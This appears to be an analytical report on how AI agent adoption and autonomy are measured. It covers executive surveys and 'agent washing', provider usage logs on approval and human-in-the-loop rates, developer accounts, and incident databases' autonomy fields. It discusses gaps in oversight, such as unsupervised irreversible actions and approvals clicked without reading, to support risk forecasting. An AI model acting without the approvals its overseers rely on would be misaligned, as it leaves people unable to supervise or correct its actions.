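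Sinequa also asked how often vendors presented chatbots as agents during evaluations, and 84% of executives chose "sometimes" or more. That is a share of executives, not of products, but the report calls it an "84% agent-washing rate" and tells buyers that a product sold as an agent probably isn't one. The answer options came with ranges, such as 51–75% for "sometimes" and 76–99% for "often". Averaging the bottom of each range gives 57%, and averaging the top gives 80%. These figures estimate how often buyers think they meet a false label, although they rely on the judgement of people the report considers easy to fool.

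The 36% is best treated as a rough figure for large companies in early 2026. The survey report was carelessly edited. Its chart of obstacles to adoption repeats the percentages from an earlier chart about business departments and contradicts the text beside it. Sinequa is also a vendor with a reason to want a low strict figure, because the report recommends investing in the kind of data systems that ChapsVision sells.

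### Experimenting, piloting and scaling

Surveys also differ in how extensively a company must use agents to count as an adopter. PwC's 79% includes every degree of adoption. PwC's *A potential pitfall with agentic AI* (2025) breaks it down into 27% of companies with limited adoption, more than a third with broad adoption and 17% with full adoption. These figures add up to 79% only if they are shares of all respondents, though PwC's main account of the survey describes the 17% as a share of adopters.

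PwC's published results don't define an agent. PwC warns that many employees were using "agentic features built into enterprise apps" to update records or answer questions, and that reports of full adoption often reflect excitement about what agents could do. A company could be counted in the 79% reporting adoption because its customer database had a new button that summarises a client's history.

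McKinsey (2025), another consultancy, reported the stages of adoption separately. Of the 1,993 people it surveyed that summer, 23% said their organisations were scaling agents, meaning expanding their use in at least one business function, such as IT or marketing. Another 39% said their organisations had begun experimenting with agents. Adding these figures gives 62%, which could be reported as the share of organisations using agents, even though no more than 10% were scaling them in any given function.

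McKinsey's next survey, in May and June 2026, had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

The share of the large organisations using agents at any stage, including experiments, rose only from 70% to 73%, so most of the growth in scaling came from organisations that had already been trying agents out. A forecaster who tracked only this share would have concluded that little had changed, although agents were probably doing far more work.

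McKinsey defined agents in the question itself as "AI systems based on foundation models that act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model.) This definition should exclude most chatbots, but it is based on what a system can do, so a system whose user approves every step would still qualify. The 2026 survey also listed chatbots and coding agents separately from other agents, so respondents with only a chatbot could report it in its own category.

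| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Stage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, spring 2025 | Technology leads at 3,500 UK businesses | "Agentic AI" | In use, including pilots | About 1% |
| PwC, April 2025 | 308 US executives | No published definition | Any adoption | 79% |
| Gartner, May–June 2025 | 360 application managers | "Some form of AI agents" | Piloting or further | 75% |
| Gartner, May–June 2025 | The same 360 | No human oversight required | Considering or further | 15% |
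| Sinequa, March 2026 | 740 executives at large companies | Respondent's own understanding | Scaling or mature | 51% |
| Sinequa, March 2026 | The same 740 | Autonomous tasks or several agents | Probably scaling or mature | 24% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | Staff at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue | Able to plan and carry out several steps | Scaling | 40% |

Adoption can appear to rise or fall over time depending on which of these surveys are compared. It appears to fall from PwC's 79% to Sinequa's 51%, but to rise from Gartner's 15% to McKinsey's 40%. Only comparisons within one survey that keeps its question the same, such as McKinsey's 27% and 40%, are much use for measuring growth.

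### What happened when the US Census Bureau changed its question

The best evidence on wording concerns AI in general rather than agents. Until October 2025, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag, of the think tank Economic Innovation Group, compares a business whose workers need AI to make what it sells with one that has only automated its customer service. Both use AI in some sense, but the second could easily have answered no.

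In November 2025 the Bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows the measured share of businesses using AI jumping from about 10% to 17%. According to Goldschlag, the share had risen from 4.6% to 10% between the start of 2024 and September 2025, so the new wording added more at once than those 20 months of growth had.

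The new series has varied much less. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports use of between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. A forecaster who joined the two series without noticing the change would see a 70% increase followed by almost no growth, and might wrongly attribute both to economic causes.

The European Union's business survey gives firms a list of eight AI technologies. The St. Louis Fed found that among European firms, use for any purpose was on average five times as common as use in production. It applied the European pattern to the 7% of American firms that reported production use in early 2025 and estimated any use at 34%, twice what the Census Bureau's new question found. Its economists suspect that a list reminds people of software they would otherwise forget, and two longer Census questionnaires with more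 detailed questions did find higher use.

These figures could differ even if every business was right about its own software. Surveys about agents can disagree for the same reason, so a gap between two of them does not measure agent washing. Sinequa's two questions come closer to measuring it because the same people answered both.

### Do official surveys ask about agents?

In at least one adoption survey, DSIT's interviewers asked businesses about five kinds of AI technology, including agentic AI. About 16% of businesses used AI, and 7% of those used agentic AI, or roughly 1% of all businesses. The more detailed results on agentic AI come from only 59 businesses.

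The glossary in DSIT's report defines agentic AI as systems that autonomously perform tasks, make decisions and take actions, based on goals, data and "learned experiences". This is close to the usual meaning, but the glossary's two examples, autonomous vehicles and robotic process automation, don't fit it. Robotic process automation only follows fixed scripts, so a British business that ran an old invoice-processing script could follow the examples and report using agentic AI.

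Some businesses may have counted older automation, including robots, as agentic AI. Of the businesses using agentic AI, 13% had used it for more than two years, so they started in early 2023 or before, more than a year before the large technology companies began selling agents. A few might have built an early agent themselves, but older automation seems more likely. Among businesses that used or planned to use AI, agentic AI was also slightly more common in agriculture, mining, manufacturing and energy (12%) than in information and communication (10%). This pattern would be less surprising if some businesses were counting robots than if they all meant software agents.

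The survey could also have undercounted agents. DSIT followed up with 100 longer interviews, in which few people recognised the term "agentic AI" and very few could explain how it worked. Someone who had never heard the term might have answered no even though their company used a real agent to sort email. With so few users in the sample, a handful of mistakes in either direction would noticeably change the result.

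Other official surveys have no separate category for agents. In Ireland's version of the EU questionnaire, the CSO's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026), the closest of the eight listed technologies is AI that automates workflows or assists in decision-making, such as AI-based robotic process automation. A real agent would fit there, but so would a tool that only recommends which supplier to use. When it asks which cloud services a business pays for, the questionnaire tells respondents to ignore AI features embedded in other software. Many of the "agents" behind PwC's 79% were embedded features like these.

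In Statistics Canada's *Business conditions in Canada, second quarter of 2026* (2026), 28.2% of AI-using businesses ticked "virtual agents or chat bots". Since 19.2% of businesses used AI, about 5% of all Canadian businesses used one or the other, but the answers don't show which. Canada has also kept the wording about "producing goods or delivering services" (Statistics Canada, 2026), so its 19.2% is not comparable with the similar American figure. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports figures for large language models, image tools, machine learning and robotics, but not for agents.

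Statisticians know about the problem. ITU's presentation *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025) lists as one difficulty the many tools now including AI "or claiming to do so". The U.S. Census Bureau tested its longer AI questionnaire on respondents in two rounds before using it. According to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) filing, it then replaced a single question on AI applications and technologies with two, one about techniques and one about business functions, to make the concepts clearer. A question about agents would need to be split in the same way, since "agent" covers both a technique and the job it does.

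### Who answers

Official surveys try to represent all businesses, most of which are small. Surveys by consultancies and vendors mostly reach managers at larger companies, where AI use is more common. In Britain, the ONS found in June 2026 that 28% of businesses with fewer than ten employees used AI, against 49% of those with at least 250. A large company also has more departments that might be using an agent, and one such department is usually enough for the company to be counted as a user.

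Weighting makes a similar difference. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to the Census Bureau's longer AI questionnaire. They found that 18% of firms used AI when each firm counted equally, but weighting firms by number of employees raised the figure to 32%. Both are correct, but the second is closer to what an executive survey of large companies measures. The response rate was only around 10%, so even this survey depends on which firms replied.

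A narrow sample can raise the figure further. In a survey by the investment firm Georgian and the research firm NewtonX, 44% of executives at large and growing Canadian business-software companies said they had adopted agentic AI (Hemmadi, 2026, *Canadian firms slow to employ AI agents, survey shows*). That is more than twice the share of Canadian businesses that use any AI at all, according to Statistics Canada. Both figures may be right, since software companies are bound to be ahead.

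Executives may also overstate what their own company does. In surveys of senior executives cited by the ONS, 71% of British firms reported using AI, compared with 35% in the ONS's own survey of businesses with at least ten employees. The ONS attributes part of the difference to executives counting any use of AI anywhere in the firm. Sinequa says executives also feel pressure to keep up with their peers. It found that 28% of companies describing their agent use as scaling or mature had only chatbots or assistants. Sinequa attributes this to confusion and a wish to look good, not deliberate deception, but its data can't separate these explanations. Neither survey checked the answers against a list of the company's software.

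Executives' plans can also be poor predictions. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported a year later that it had. Businesses in the Census survey predicted their own AI use more accurately. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to be using AI within six months, and actual use by the end of June matched this (Federal Reserve, 2026). Predicting their own AI use six months ahead was probably easier than predicting its effect on jobs.

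Technical staff might be better placed to answer than executives. Luxembourg's statistics office, STATEC (2025), directs its version of the EU survey to the head of computing or a senior colleague in that department, and DSIT likewise asked for the person responsible for technology. These people know what the company has bought, but they may not know what employees have started using on their own.

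This unapproved use, often called "shadow AI", lowers the figures, and DSIT acknowledges that its survey can't detect it. In Britain, the ONS found that 55% of workers used AI for work or education, compared with 35% of businesses, although the workers' figure includes the self-employed and some use outside work. The American questionnaire allows a closer comparison because the same firms answered both parts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. It also reports that some firms adopted AI that their workers did not use in their tasks.

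These comparisons cover AI of all kinds, and most unapproved use probably involves ordinary chatbots. None of the surveys measures how many employees run agents without permission. Even a small number could matter for risk, since an agent an employee has connected to company email can act there without the IT department knowing it exists. Executive overstatement and shadow use therefore don't simply cancel out, because overstatement adds companies with no agents to the count, while shadow use hides agents that may have the least supervision.

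### Asking about supervision instead

A few surveys ask how people oversee their AI, which is closer to what a risk forecaster needs. Sinequa asked companies how they check the output of their agents. A person checked every step at 17% of companies and reviewed the outputs at another 36%. Others relied mainly on monitoring dashboards (19%), spot checks (16%) or automated evaluation (10%), and 2% had no formal process. The report counts the first four methods as human oversight, but glancing at a dashboard once a week gives a person much less control than approving each action.

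In DSIT's survey, 67% of businesses using AI reported significant human input or checking, and 2% reported none. Most of these businesses used AI to write text, so a person would normally have read the result anyway.

Questions about trust produced similar results. *But is that real work?* (Kulp, 2025) describes a survey of more than 600 technology leaders by *Harvard Business Review* and Workato, which sells software for connecting business systems. Only 6% fully trusted agents to run essential business processes from start to finish, and 43% trusted them only with routine tasks. Workato's chief information officer, Carter Busse, said many current agents may do simple things such as creating IT support tickets. But trust is an attitude, and a manager who distrusts an agent may still leave it running unsupervised because nobody has time to check it.

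Respondents also may not apply a strict definition when a survey gives them one. Sinequa asked executives what share of their AI budget went to "fully autonomous" agents that decide and act without human intervention. Executives at 60% of companies said a quarter or more, although only 29% of companies had such an agent at any stage. Some of that money may be for future projects, and some probably pays for assistants.

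A better question would leave out the word "agent" and use the Census Bureau's two-week window: "In the last two weeks, did any AI system in this business send, buy, change or delete something without a person approving that action?" Businesses would then answer no for a chatbot sold as an agent and yes for an "assistant" that took such actions without approval. A follow-up could ask how many such actions there were, because surveys currently count a company with one agent that files support tickets the same as a company with thousands handling payments. Many respondents would have to look up the answer in the software's logs.

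## What usage records and developers' accounts show about autonomy in practice

The companies that run AI agents keep logs that could show how autonomously the agents work in practice. When an agent books a boiler repair, the log can show when it started, which tools it used, when it stopped, and whether anyone clicked "approve" before it paid the deposit. These records don't depend on what the seller calls the product or on anyone's memory.

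Researchers can use usage logs to measure how long an agent works before it stops, how many steps it takes before a person intervenes, or how often users let it act without asking. These measures can give conflicting results. An agent can work alone for an hour reading reviews of heating engineers without doing anything that could go badly wrong, while paying a £500 deposit takes only a few seconds.

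### Anthropic's two sets of records

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. It defined an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. This broad definition includes an assistant that sends a message only after someone presses "send", and it doesn't require the model to direct its own work. But it excludes chatbots that have no tools, even if they are sold as agents, so the data leave out the crudest kind of agent washing.

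Some of the records come from the company's API, which other firms' software uses to access its models. The unit in these records is a "tool call", a single use of a tool by the model. The API covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could not reliably link separate calls into sessions, so they could not follow an agent through a whole job. The other records come from Claude Code, the company's own programming agent. These show whole sessions, but only for one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software.

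### A short median and a long tail

The researchers measured the length of each Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

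A journalist could truthfully report from these data that agents usually stop within a minute, based on the median, or that they now work alone for almost twice as long, based on the longest turns. The longest few turns in every thousand can double in length without changing the median. Anthropic also attributes the steady median partly to growth in the number of users. New users tend to give the agent less freedom, so a constant supply of them could hide longer turns among people who have used it for months.

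A forecaster who relied on the median would conclude that nothing had changed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people came back from the holidays with more narrowly defined work. A forecast that had the longest turns doubling every three months, to reach 12 hours by January 2027, would therefore have been too high within a month.

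Only one turn in a thousand is this long, but these turns matter disproportionately for risk. A 45-minute turn contains as much working time as 60 median turns, and an early mistake in it has more time to affect later steps.

Turn length is also a rough measure of autonomy because it depends on how fast the model generates text. Anthropic sells a faster mode that generates text 2.5 times as quickly, which could shorten a 45-minute turn to as little as 18 minutes with no change in supervision. The company argues that models could handle more autonomy than users give them, partly because the evaluation group METR estimated that one of Anthropic's models could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours. But it accepts that this figure, which measures task difficulty, is not directly comparable with turn length.

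### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. The audit that rated Claude Code anywhere from level 1 to level 4 covered only the available settings, while these records show how often people choose the most permissive one.

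Anthropic interprets the increase as trust that builds gradually, but some of it may be due to selection. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted automatic approval from the start. The researchers would need to compare the same people's early and late sessions to separate the two explanations.

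Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. The study attributes this to beginners checking each action beforehand, and so rarely needing to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the two figures don't show that closer watching fully replaces the missing approvals, because a turn may go uninterrupted either when nothing is wrong or when the user isn't watching. In addition, 7% of interruptions weren't about oversight, since the user stopped the agent after getting enough help to carry on alone.

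The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. A buyer who switched to a model that asked fewer questions would therefore have a more autonomous system with the same product name and settings.

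### A million tool calls

For the API, the researchers drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. Privacy rules prevented them from reading the records themselves, so they used Claude, the company's own model, to classify the calls. Claude classified 73% as having a human in the loop in some way and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is probably too high, so at least 27% of the calls probably ran with no human involvement visible in the records. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications against data they could inspect, Claude sometimes found a human where there was none, but was nearly always right when it found no human involved. For instance, a record may contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. Anthropic also can't see what its customers do afterwards, so a call that looks unsupervised may still get a human check,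 such as an employee reading every draft before it leaves the company.

Risk forecasters can't calculate the number they would most like to know, how many actions were both irreversible and unsupervised, from the two published percentages. The 0.8% of calls that were irreversible amounts to about 8,000 in the sample, and a person might have been involved in all of them or in none. If people were involved as often as in other calls, roughly 2,000 irreversible actions, or 0.2% of the sample, had no human in the loop. That assumption could easily be wrong. Customers may take extra care with irreversible actions, but the study also found that human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex.

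These figures are also shares of actions, not of agents. Suppose a programmer supervises one coding agent that makes 97 tool calls, while three unsupervised email agents make one call each. A person is involved in 97% of the calls, but three of the four agents run unsupervised. Coding agents make many calls per job, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample, so the figures could substantially understate the share of agents that run unsupervised.

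Some of the tool calls could not have harmed anyone. The researchers could not tell whether an agent's financial trades were real or simulated, and they believe many apparent data thefts were safety tests. If a forecaster divides real incidents by all tool calls, including tests, the incident rate will look lower than it is. Chatbots mislabelled as agents have a similar effect when incidents are divided by the number of products.

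The data come from a single provider with a commercial interest in the results. Long turns make its product look capable, and a high rate of human involvement reassures regulators. The study also recommends against rules requiring a person to approve every action, which would make Claude Code less convenient. However, it discloses weaknesses in its figures, including the finding that Claude overestimates human involvement.

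### How builders describe their own agents

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents and interviewed development teams for 20 case studies. The main results of their paper, *Measuring Agents in Production*, cover only the 86 survey responses that described systems in production or being piloted with real users.

In the survey, 68% of deployed systems take at most 10 steps before a human intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. An agent arranging a boiler repair could use 10 steps finding three engineers, reading their reviews and asking each for a quote. The survey's research prototypes ran for considerably more steps, so the limit seems to come partly from what companies are willing to deploy.

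In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent helps clinicians get insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifying risks, always in that order. The model works independently within each stage but can't change the plan. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated test environment with strict automated checks. Other teams gave their agents read-only access, so an agent could report a fault in a live system but not try to fix it.

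Sinequa's definition of an agent excludes prescribed workflows, so as few as four of the 20 systems would qualify, even though all 20 came from a study of agents by people who know the field well. A forecaster who assumes that all 20 choose their own steps will overestimate what they do.

The 68% figure is less reliable than one drawn from logs would be, because it comes from 60 people who estimated or remembered how their own systems behave, and because a "step" has no standard size. One team may count a database search as a step, while another counts writing a whole program. Even in a random sample of 60, chance could shift the figure by about 12 percentage points either way.

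The sample was also not random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks, social media, a Berkeley summit on agents and an online course. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and all worked for companies that allowed them to talk. The researchers describe their results as evidence about leading practice, not as estimates of how common each design is. People who attend a summit on agents probably build more ambitious systems than most companies do, so ordinary deployments in 2025 may have had even tighter limits. Models have improved a great deal since then, and teams may have loosened those limits.

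### AI-written code at Google

The share of code that AI writes isn't a measure of autonomy, though it is easy to mistake for one. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI's share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026. Human developers review the code after AI writes it, and the increase alone doesn't show that they supervise the work less.

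Google DeepMind concluded in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) that parts of AI research were being automated but that humans remained involved. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

*AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that as of September, 91.3% of code changes were written mainly by AI, but only 11.9% were "fully autonomous". If both percentages describe the same set of changes, about 79% were mainly the AI's work but still needed substantial human direction. It would then be fair to say either that AI writes nine-tenths of the code or that it completes about an eighth of the changes by itself.

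According to Huxiu, "fully autonomous" covers changes made with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. This cut-off can overstate autonomy. An engineer could ask for a new feature, then tell the AI to handle a case it had missed, and the change would still count as fully autonomous. A stricter cut-off would put the fully autonomous share below 11.9%. The cut-off can also understate autonomy, because three brief instructions during a long job are enough to move a change into the other 88%.

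In late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next models, though the phrase suggests a system that rebuilds itself. Such help is compatible with people steering 88% of the changes, so the remark is not evidence that supervision disappeared in the weeks after the report.

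### Did practice move toward the label during 2026?

Agents did more of the work. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports GitHub figures showing that agents drafted 17% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in March and more than 40% in September. The number they drafted rose roughly sixfold, to 110 million in September. These figures imply that pull requests without an agent's first draft also grew, and may nearly have doubled. Some of those may have come from people who ran an agent on their own computer and submitted the result themselves, in which case agents' true share is higher.

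*GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) describes a developer who types a short instruction and walks away. Minutes later, a finished change arrives in the review queue. The agent works alone until then, which is much closer to the label "autonomous" than a tool that suggests the next line of code. But a person can still reject the whole change, so the pull request count shows how many first drafts agents wrote without showing who made the final decision on them.

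An extreme case shows how much that review can matter. In October, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) reported in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* that they had left Google's model to find and fix causes of slowness in a large program. It ran unattended for 11 hours, about 15 times as long as the 45-minute turns in the tail of Anthropic's data. The engineers then rejected four of its optimisations and shipped two, which cut one preparation step by about 40% in long sessions. Google chose this example to launch a product, so it shows what had become possible rather than what was typical.

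OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, but people still set priorities and judge the results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running AI models.

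Someone running five agents at once can't supervise each as closely as someone running one, even if each agent's log shows the same number of approvals.

So in programming, practice probably did move toward the label. Agents began more of the work and could run for longer, and more human checking seems to have shifted to the end of the job. The size of the change is uncertain because the later figures don't repeat the February measures. Another Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, but it ends before GitHub's sharpest growth. There is much less evidence from outside programming. In the February study, no other field accounted for more than a few per cent of tool calls. Software is also unusually easy to test before anyone relies on it.

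### What a log can and cannot settle

Usage logs can provide some information that adoption surveys don't. An executive answering a survey may not know whether the company's "agent" has ever sent an email by itself, but a complete log would show every time it did. Researchers can also count the actions in a log and use the total as the denominator when calculating risk per action.

A log can't show whether the person who clicked "approve" had read the request. If an agent requests approval 50 times in an afternoon and the user agrees within a second each time, the log contains 50 approvals but little evidence of oversight. The time between request and click would be a useful clue, and developers could publish it without revealing anyone's work.

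Usage records also rarely include the label a product is sold under. Anthropic can see that a customer's software called a tool, but not whether the customer sells that software as an agent, an assistant or a chatbot. The records can therefore show how autonomously systems behave, but not what share of products sold as agents behave that way. To measure that share, someone would have to match product names to logs, one vendor at a time.

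Developers also decide which records outsiders may use. Anthropic gave METR deep access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason to keep research methods secret, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold a count of irreversible actions that no human approved, since competitors would learn very little from it about how to build a better model.

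## How incident databases record autonomy, and what happens when the records are checked

Outsiders who can't see a company's logs can still read about publicly reported failures in four large collections: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). All four depend heavily on news articles, which rarely mention what a human approved. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compared the four and found that none required its records to include the details of how an agent failed, such as its autonomy and the tools it could use.

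### What each database counts as one incident

The AI Incident Database relies on people sending in articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents and that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors send in articles they happen to come across rather than searching systematically. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, and that the most active were current or former editors. The number of incidents recorded therefore depends partly on what a small group of people read.

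Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, ask editors to consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If so, the event doesn't belong in the database, even if the organisation involved calls its program "AI". This test keeps out some AI washing, but an incident caused by a real AI chatbot passes whether the seller calls the product a chatbot or an agent.

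Each AIID record covers one event, however many articles describe it, and editors add a lawsuit filed a year later to the existing record. Richards and colleagues found between 1 and 58 reports per incident. But it is often unclear where one event ends. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of an algorithm. Editors could treat it as one incident or as one per family. The same problem arises when an agent makes the same mistake for thousands of users. If editors recorded that as one incident, it would count the same as an agent deleting one person's photographs.

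Atherton and McGregor count a near miss only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. An incident in which a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts, but one in which the robot detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. An approval step is also a built-in safeguard, so if a householder refuses an agent's request to pay a fraudulent plumber, the refusal probably isn't recorded. If an agent with no approval step sent the money and the bank stopped the payment, that would count. The rule suits a database of harm, but it probably means that recorded near misses come disproportionately from systems without approval steps.

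The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) is also curated by hand, and it includes public controversies as well as harm. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 20 AIAAIC records and 16 AIID records with "agent" in the title and found only six events in both. Counting agent incidents in just one of these databases will therefore miss many that the other has.

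The OECD has automated nearly the whole process. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service called Event Registry groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident involves actual harm, while a hazard could plausibly have led to harm. Another model then writes a summary and fills in fields such as the country, the type of harm and its severity. The OECD does not list autonomy among the fields it names.

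The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. A lawsuit that AIID's editors would attach to an existing record can therefore count as a new incident in the monitor. This is probably one reason the monitor has about ten times as many records as AIID. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker (the MIT tracker) takes all its incidents from AIID. A language model reclassifies them by cause, type of risk and severity. The process isn't very precise yet. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot checks that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents.

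The tracker attributes each incident to a human or to an AI, a category that could easily be mistaken for a measure of autonomy. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the human share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, but this doesn't mean AI systems became less autonomous. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, and when a person uses one to commit fraud, the tracker attributes the incident to a human. The repository also lists "autonomy", with novelty and imminence, in its classification of national security threats, but this seems to describe the threat more than the user's part in the event.

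| Collection | How events arrive | What makes one record | Records in 2026 | Autonomy field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | People submit articles and editors review them | One event or connected episode | 1,505 | Optional, on a minority of records |
| AIAAIC | Curators choose from public sources | One incident or controversy | 2,249 | None |
| OECD monitor | Software gathers news and language models sort it | One cluster of articles | 14,530, including hazards | None named |
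| MIT tracker | From AIID | Same as AIID | Same as AIID | Only as a type of threat |

### An autonomy field that ends in June 2024

Wang and colleagues write that neither AIID nor AIAAIC records autonomy. That is true of AIID's standard form, but some of its records carry extra annotations from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page gives three levels of autonomy:

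- Level 1: the AI "operates independently with no simultaneous human oversight".
- Level 2: the AI acts on its own, but a human "actively observes the behavior" and can step in at any moment to overrule it.
- Level 3: the AI only offers information and "suggested decisions or actions", and a human chooses whether to go ahead.

The numbers run opposite to Feng and colleagues' scale, so level 1 is the most autonomous. An agent that pays a plumber's deposit without asking would be level 1, and an assistant that waits for someone to press "send" would be level 3.

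Level 2 is harder to apply because CSET's wording varies. The charts page requires a human who "actively observes", but the definition in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* requires only that a human can observe and override the system. An agent with a live log that nobody reads would be level 1 under the first wording and level 2 under the second. Two annotators classified each incident independently, which helps catch careless mistakes but wouldn't necessarily resolve this ambiguity.

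Few records have these annotations. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 annotated records in 2024, when AIID held more than 750 incidents. CSET's own totals range from more than 200, in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, to nearly 300. Even 300 would be about a fifth of the 1,505 incidents AIID held in June 2026.

A bigger problem is that CSET applied the annotations only from June 2022 to June 2024. AIID's only systematic autonomy field therefore ends just before large technology companies began selling agents, so it misses the period that matters most for agent washing.

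An older set of annotations, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, lists 31 incidents with high autonomy, 36 with medium, 14 with low and 10 where the level was unclear. About a third of these 91 incidents involved a system that acted with no human in the loop. Many of the systems were not agents, since the most common applications included driving software, recommendation engines and facial recognition. A recommendation engine can run without a human and never pursue a goal over several steps, so even an autonomy field filled in for every incident would not identify the agents by itself.

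AIID's editors can now mark agents. The guide that Atherton and McGregor published in October 2026 expands the database's standard vocabulary for "AI agent systems" and "AI coding assistants". These terms describe a type of system, not how much the system did alone. Editors don't have to research old records again, so the number of incidents tagged as involving agents may jump in late 2026 simply because the vocabulary changed. The US Census Bureau's measure of AI use also jumped when the Bureau reworded its question.

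### Why counts follow the news

Most harm never reaches an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six filters. For example, an AI booking agent might pay a £60 deposit to a heating engineer who never turns up.

1. Detection: the householder has to notice that the money is gone.
2. Attribution: they have to blame the agent's choice as well as the engineer.
3. Recording: some record has to survive, such as a complaint or the agent's log.
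4. Disclosure and reporting: the record has to reach someone who will report it.
5. Capture: the database has to pick up the report.
6. Scope: the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

If half of all cases passed each filter, only one in 64 would end up in the database.

Mengesha and colleagues expect the filters to let through sudden, dramatic and obviously AI-related events most often, especially in fashionable fields and when the victims speak English and have the resources to complain. Slow or widely spread harm usually goes unrecorded. The word "agent" probably helps an event through, because it makes the AI's part obvious and gives a journalist a topical story. The same lost deposit would be less likely to get through if the product were called a "booking assistant". This follows from how the funnel works, but Mengesha and colleagues did not measure the effect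 of product names.

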